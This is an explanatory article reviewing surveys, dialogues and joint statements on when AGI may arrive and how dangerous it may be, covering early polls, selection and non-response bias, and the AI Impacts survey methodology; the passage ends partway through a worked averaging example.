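# What AI Researchers Agree On About the Timing and Dangers of AGI: Surveys, Dialogues and Joint Statements

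## What experts are asked, and what would count as agreement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. For more than fifty years, AI researchers have been asking one another when it will arrive. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years off. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, counted eleven more surveys between 2006 and their own. Over time, the questions have widened to include whether such machines could lead to catastrophe and whether people will use technology to raise their own abilities.

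Much of the demand for answers comes from people who have to plan. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019, justifies the survey as an aid to policy and decision-making. Answers can also inform research priorities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of those asked about research on reducing AI's risks, 70% thought society should give it more priority.

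People also cite the answers in public arguments. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), counts researchers' warnings among the things that moved self-improving AI to the center of public debate. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an attack on one of the leading AI companies that begins with the words "Experts agree that". Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Opinion may well have changed since then. But "experts agree" can mean several different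 things, and evidence that it is true in one sense often doesn't show that it is true in another.

### The terms

AGI has no settled definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to dozens of related but not equivalent definitions in the literature. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defines it as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A system that outperformed the best scientists at research but could not do payroll work would meet only the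 second of these definitions.

The research group AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, uses two terms of its own instead of "AGI". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Others define HLMI differently, so the dates forecast for it aren't directly comparable. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the machines need only do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. That survey's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house.

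Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word for an HLMI that recursively improves itself, a definition that assumes how superintelligence would arise. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This would include a world in which everyone survives but machines hold power permanently. Human enhancement means raising human abilities through drugs, genetics, brain-computer interfaces or brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer.

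The definition of AGI can change a forecast by decades. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences without using the word AGI in the questionnaire. They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI managing 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance of it managing 99% within 50 years. Both questions went to the same people, so a journalist who used "AGI" for either threshold could report someone who gave the median answers as expecting it in 2043 or in 2068, with no change in that person's views.

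In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use, and both from measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Even they blur this distinction when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, since AI Impacts told its respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

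### Numbers, reasons and signatures

In a survey, a researcher asks many people the same questions, collects their answers as probabilities or years, and combines them. This makes it possible to compare groups and repeat the survey later. Standing panels involve the same people each time, and forecasting tournaments add scores for accuracy. In all of these, whoever writes the questions sets their terms, and some people object to those terms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part, so its averages don't reflect his objection. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

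Interviews and written dialogues collect people's reasons. An interviewer can ask what a respondent meant, and two people who debate in writing can find out exactly where they disagree. Even a comment box can clarify an answer. Some of the people whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned entered dates more than 5,000 years away, and a few explained in the comments that they meant "never". Without the comments, their answers would have looked like very late forecasts rather than rejections of the premise. But open-ended replies take a lot of work to analyze. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a single open question about what worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team tried automated methods on the replies and ended up sorting them by hand. Long conversations take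 even more work, so collections of them tend to be small.

A joint statement is a short text that people either sign or don't. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The count later reached 1,386. Signers could add comments, and these differ a good deal. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI really will matter as much as electricity did, society should be deliberate about it. Ilya Sutskever, commenting on the later version, warned that the plan works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. A list of signatures is good evidence that many insiders will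 publicly back a request, but it is poor evidence of what they expect to happen, and it leaves out everyone who read the text and did not sign.

### What a median leaves out

Most survey results reach the public as a single figure, usually a median. Suppose five researchers each name the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of existing, and they answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2120. The median is the middle answer, 2045. The mean, the total divided by five, is 2060, which is later than the median because of the one very late forecast. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 2035 to 2070, or 35 years.

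A year later the same five answer again, with 2028, 2030, 2045, 2097 and 2200. The two early forecasters have moved earlier and the two late ones much later, so the interquartile range has grown from 35 years to 67 and the mean has risen to 2080. Someone who saw only the median, which is still 2045, would miss these changes.

In real surveys, the mean and median often differ widely. On the question about 90% of paid tasks, Gruetzemacher and colleagues got a median of 25 years and a mean of 65. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, the same as a year earlier, but the mean was 16.2%. The interquartile range was 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of the respondents must have answered 19% or more. Saying that "researchers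 put the risk at 5%" is therefore accurate for the middle respondent but misleading about the group as a whole.

Some forecasts are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked the experts when this would happen, assuming it does. The median was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A person who holds both views gives a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it happens by 2050, and reaches even odds some time between 2050 and 2065.

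### Four things people call consensus

One kind of agreement is giving similar numbers. LEAP also includes superforecasters, generalists who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their median probability for the AGI question was 80%, the same as the experts', and their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. But similar medians can hide disagreement within each group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030. Two people can also give the same number for incompatible reasons, in which case their forecasts will diverge when new evidence appears.

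Forecasts can move in the same direction and still be far apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116, which still left the two 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues find the same drift toward earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and treat the direction as a much firmer result than any particular year. Forecasts do sometimes move later, though. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that this was two years later than the site's forecasters had predicted a year before.

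Signed statements show that people agree with the same sentence, and some surveys measure this too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone could agree with that whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. The same 111 experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This agreement may be enough to justify a research budget, but it does not show that the two camps expect the same future.

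The most demanding kind of agreement is on what evidence would settle a dispute. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's mind on the larger matter. Two researchers whose dates for AGI are forty years apart might still agree that a certain result within three years would change one of their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable triggers of this sort for governments, such as AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own. But good cruxes are hard to find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups had forecast the year about equally well, so its results gave neither much reason to change its view. Sarma and colleagues also report that people who share a workplace, training and evidence still reach sharply different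 views of timing and risk, a disagreement that better definitions and more data will not end by themselves.

This last kind of agreement is probably the most useful to decision-makers because it shows them what to watch, but it is also the hardest to detect with a poll about dates.

### Knowing AI and knowing its future

The people who build AI seem a natural group to ask these questions, because they know how current systems work and where they fail, and they often hear of advances before anyone else. Grace and colleagues count them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, but warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect its course. Money, regulation and the supply of electricity can each speed up or delay AI progress by years, and researchers learn little about them from training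 neural networks.

Researchers also get less practice at long-range forecasting than at research. They usually learn within days or weeks whether the guess behind an experiment was right, but they can't check a forecast about 2050 that quickly. Some surveys try to get round this by including questions that can be checked soon. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four to see how good their respondents were at forecasting in general, including whether cars that drive themselves under most conditions would be available by the end of 2019.

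When the Forecasting Research Institute checked earlier predictions for three AI benchmarks, it found that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated progress, so turning to skilled forecasters is not a simple remedy. The University College London team values researchers' opinions because they show how the people closest to the technology, and with the most influence over it, see its risks now. The team does not claim that these opinions have predictive power. A survey read this way can be accurate even if every forecast in it turns out wrong. No expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so readers who want dates have no direct way to tell whose deserve more weight.

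## Who counts as an expert: the early polls and their samples

Without track records, pollsters have had to identify experts by other criteria, such as their field, their citations or the conferences they attend. Each criterion produces a sample with a different mix of opinions. The early polls are small and often crude, but they show how much a result can depend on who received the questionnaire.

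### Computer scientists in 1972

The earliest known poll, reported in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie mentions a lecture series at University College London only as the origin of the article, though later accounts sometimes say the poll was taken there.

The respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the answers as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. The figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of respondents. On that reading, 18 of 62 expected human-level machines within twenty years, and the median answer was fifty years,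 or 2022.

The 1972 forecasts count against the common idea that researchers have always said human-level AI was "twenty years" away. They were also later than those in most subsequent polls, which Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* put it only thirty or forty years away. That comparison is rough, since someone in 1972 who had 35 years in mind may have chosen fifty because no option was closer.

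Michie also reported answers to a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Michie doesn't explain how the 67 respondents were chosen or how many others declined, so nobody can now tell whether they were typical computer scientists or unusually hopeful ones. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

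### Conference audiences

When polling picked up again in the 2000s, much of it took place at conferences, where a few dozen informed people had already gathered. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

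Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build AGI directly. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organizations, and one was a patent attorney. The respondents gave dates for four milestones. The median year for a 50% chance was 2030 for an AI that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality science. Nearly everyone agreed that the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, would not come before the others.

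The respondents disagreed on the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass as human. Another suspected that a program could pass the third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. So even among like-minded specialists, "human level" meant several different achievements.

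Unexpectedly, respondents' dates moved by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion a year for AGI research, although a typo meant that some of them read $1 billion (AI Impacts, *AGI-09 Survey*). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought a large increase in funding would slow progress by turning scholars into administrators. In their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reasonably argue that these views were probably sincere, since the respondents stood to gain from such funding.

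Respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from each of three developers: an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it.

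At AI@50, held at Dartmouth, 100 of 123 voters thought machines would not be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence for more than fifty years, if ever. Most of the AGI-09 group expected human-level AI within a few decades, so it is hard to accept the claim by Goertzel and colleagues that their AGI-09 results broadly agree with those from AI@50. Part of the gap must come from the wording, because simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence is a higher bar than passing a Turing test. But the audiences also differed, since a researcher who thinks AGI is impossible, or two centuries away, has little reason to attend a conference on how to build it.

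This is selection bias, which occurs when the way people get into a sample is related to what they will say. It can happen without any dishonesty, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. Surveying a thousand people at AGI conferences would only give a more precise estimate of what people at those conferences think.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled attendees at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 and collected 35 forms, from about 41% of those present. It asked when a machine would be able to substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, which is a stricter standard than the Turing test. The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Two of the 35 respondents thought such a machine would never exist.

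When asked about the consequences, respondents put most of their probability on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the two peaks in the chart do not just reflect a split between two opposing camps. The organizers also asked for the chance that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. The question was a sensible check on people's judgment, though a single event is weak evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting.

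Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents "an already self-selected group" and advised readers to treat the results with great caution. They noted that their dates were compatible with those from AGI-09 and from a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein, which drew 888 replies, many of them from AI optimists. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the polls drew on overlapping circles and some of the same people probably answered more than one.

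### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the same questions to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were skeptical of large claims about AI. The second group came from two AGI conferences held in Oxford in December 2012. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

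The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a lower bar than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Assuming it would exist, they then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty years. Finally, they divided 100 points among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity.

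| | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | Most-cited authors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 of 88 (49%) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 26 of 250 (10%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 170 of 549 (31%) |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
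| Superintelligence within 30 years | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Outcome: existential catastrophe (extremely bad) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Outcome: more bad than good | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Outcome: roughly neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Outcome: more good than bad | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Outcome: extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the ratings of outcomes are means.

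People quote the last column, which the AGI conferences dominate. The conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs, although the median in every other group was 2048 or later. The choice of groups also affects the estimate of danger. The overall figure for existential catastrophe is 18%, but even the Greek association and the most-cited authors, who had no evident stake in the subject, gave it a chance that works out at about 7% across their 55 replies. If Müller and Bostrom had polled only those two groups, the reported risk would have been less than half as high.

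Summaries of polls can also attribute results to the wrong group. The table in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 beside the most-cited authors, but those dates are for all four groups combined. The most-cited authors' own median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the combined figure.

Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their averages. Only 4% of respondents gave that answer when asked by what year HLMI would be 50% likely, but 16.5% did when asked about 90%, so the claim that experts see HLMI as very likely by 2075 leaves out about a sixth of them. Müller and Bostrom also present the ratings of outcomes as views on superintelligence, but the question mentioned only HLMI. Someone who expected ordinary automation to do more good than harm, and never expected superintelligence, could have answered it.

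The groups disagreed widely about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. The typical AGI conference-goer gave a 90% chance of it happening within thirty years, while the typical most-cited author gave a 50% chance. Almost everyone gave a low chance of it happening within two years. In the AGI group, 46% picked whole brain emulation as a promising route to HLMI, but none of the most-cited authors did.

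### The people who did not answer

The reply rates in the table point to a separate problem, non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. It can make the results unrepresentative even if the people invited were a representative sample.

Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 replied, and about half of those, some 14 people, put a 50% chance of HLMI later than 2050. The share of all 100 who held that view could be anywhere from 14%, if all 71 who did not reply would have given earlier dates, to 85%, if they would all have given later ones. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone don't rule out a figure well away from one half.

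Skeptics in particular may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that even formulating it was a waste of time. The highest reply rates also came from the two groups whose members had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized. They knew who was asking, and they knew from the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

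To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to reply. Of the three who did, the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the conference expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents leaned toward later dates, but acknowledged that three replies were too few to settle the question. The three were also a poor sample of the non-respondents, since they may simply have been busy the first time, and the follow-up got no replies from people who objected as strongly as Dreyfus did.

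Some objectors do respond, though. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one anonymous respondent said they had no interest in the questions and no opinion about them.

### Asking people who work on the risk

The advantage of polling people who study catastrophes, rather than AI researchers, is that they have thought about the danger. But many of them took up the work because they were already worried.

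In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, the same as for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology. The median was 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

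The median chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as the median for extinction caused by AI. For war, the medians were 30% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction. Taken at face value, the AI figures mean that the typical respondent thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom don't give the number of respondents, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Most of those present worked on dangers other than AI, such as asteroids or nuclear weapons, so the 5% was not a case of AI specialists promoting their own subject, though the respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophic risks.

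In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. The survey went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Answers to the second question differed widely by employer, with a median of 70% among MIRI respondents and 26% among those from OpenAI.

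Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organizations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. Even someone at the center of a small field can misjudge what colleagues think, which is a good reason to poll them.

Another survey from the same year, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, went to four of the same organizations and to many smaller ones. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The question covered deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's left out, so the median should if anything have been higher than Bensinger's 30%. Part of the difference is due to MIRI staff, who were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other. But the median in Bensinger's survey is still 26% without MIRI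 staff and those who named no employer. The format may also have mattered, because the other survey offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%.

The most recent poll of this kind dates from February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The poll defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs.

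That 25% is five times the median that Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers in 2023, but the questions differ. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, and one respondent put most of the probability on events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Grace and colleagues asked only about AI and set no end date.

As soon as the summit's results appeared, a critic who works in the field objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had given them memos by central members of the circle that held those ideas, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organizer conceded that the guest list leaned toward the circle but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many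 attendees had probably answered before reading them.

The answer about the memos is reasonable, but it doesn't address who was invited. Another commenter added that selection affects the estimates of when AGI will arrive as well as the estimates of risk. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years is less likely to make a career of AI safety, and people who worry about the present harms of AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. The poll is still useful for learning what an influential group believes. It also had a result that a crude account of groupthink would not predict. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly toward less effort on the danger of AI itself taking over.

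### What a gap between groups can show

AGI researchers gave earlier dates in their public predictions as well as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. In a collection of such predictions, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds the median AGI researcher about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. That gap is not necessarily the size of the bias, so adjusting forecasts by two decades may not correct for it.

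But the gap has several possible causes, and AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* sets out the main ones. Optimists may be more likely to join the specialty (a selection effect), people may underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), or AGI researchers may know something that others have yet to learn. The first two would be reasons to discount the AGI researchers' dates, and the third a reason to prefer them. All three predict the same gap, so its size can't distinguish between them. Data on what people believed before they chose their specialty, or on whose short-range forecasts came true, would help, but the early polls collected neither.

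80,000 Hours makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies, who expect AGI soonest. They are not a neutral sample because they need to raise money, but they see the next systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Small samples also make the groups harder to compare. The median date from Müller and Bostrom's AGI group was ten years earlier than the one from the most-cited authors, but the mean dates were almost the same, 2073 and 2072. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group and 10% in the Greek association, so some of the difference between those two may come from who chose to answer. At the 2011 conference, Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, computer scientists and others on the outcomes of machine intelligence, but with 35 people in four categories, only a very large difference would have shown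 up. All 35 had also chosen to attend the same conference, so comparing them with each other can't reveal a leaning they all shared.

The estimated chance of catastrophe ranges from 6% in one group to 24% in another, so any single figure for "experts" depends partly on whom one counts. One remedy is to ask many more people, as Grace and colleagues did by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues. This reduces the influence of people who are especially enthusiastic or worried, but it also includes many who may never have thought hard about the question.

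## Turning answers into a date: the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The 2023 round was by far the largest of the first three, but its forecasts are now three years old and show what researchers believed a year after ChatGPT came out.

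The published dates are calculated from the respondents' answers, and it's possible that no respondent gave them. Each person entered a few numbers, and the analysts fitted a curve to each person's numbers and then averaged the curves. The wording of the question, the format of the answer and the method of averaging all shift the resulting date, in some cases by decades.

### Recruiting the authors

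In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, or 20,066 people. It tested the survey on two random groups of 1,003, offered payment to only one group, and decided to pay everyone $50 after comparing the response rates.

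About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%, and the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. These rates are normal for surveys of this size. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a 2025 survey, got 4%.

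The change of venues could have skewed the comparison between 2022 and 2023, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

Women took part at 66% of the average rate, authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84%. In all three surveys, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date. The breakdown by seniority on AI Impacts' survey page shows little difference between heavily cited authors and the rest, but it covers views on risk rather than timing.

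Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told people that it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". The sample is therefore less vulnerable to the enthusiasm that affected the conference polls, but many of the forecasts are first impressions.

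### Two questions and two formats

AI Impacts asked about human-level performance in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), where machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to leave out work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

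AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the number of years until they thought the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. Each person used the same format throughout the survey, and both formats produced three pairs of a year and a probability.

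*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the following medians for the raw answers from 2023.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
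| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents predicted HLMI sooner when they had to name a year than when they had to give a probability for a fixed number of years, although both formats measure the same belief and should give the same answers. The typical person who named a year saw a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical person in the fixed-years format gave only 30% for that period and reached 50% at 40 years. The averaged curves reach 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues also found later dates from the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022.

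They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities format assumes HLMI will become 90% likely at some point, which may nudge people toward treating it as inevitable. Someone who doubts it will ever happen can give a low probability in the fixed-years format, but has to make up a distant year in the fixed-probabilities format. Some people evidently did, since the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years but the mean was about 1,300. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years.

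### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts could not directly average answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, so it first converted each person's three answers into a cumulative probability curve. The curve starts at zero, never falls, and gives the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each future year.

The curves come from the gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a density at time t proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or compresses it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer searched for the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the fitted ones.

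A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the fitting changes some people's answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, turning odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. Such errors are easy to miss when the fit is measured by squared gaps, because a difference of a few percentage points counts the same near 50% as near 100%. Adamczewski considers the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses he examined. When he replaced the gamma curves with a more flexible kind he had developed, which passes through all three points, the combined result barely changed. The poor fits are therefore a reason for caution about individual curves, but they hardly affect the published dates.

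The next step, combining the curves, makes more difference. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, which gives a new curve. The published date is the year this curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents have medians of 5, 40 and 100 years, and each one's forecast is an exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family (k = 1). A respondent whose median is m years then gives the milestone a 1 − 2^(−t/m) chance of arriving within t years.

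| Years from now | Median of 5 years | Median of 40 years | Median of 100 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 16% | 7% | 33% |
| 26 | 97% | 36% | 16% | 50% |
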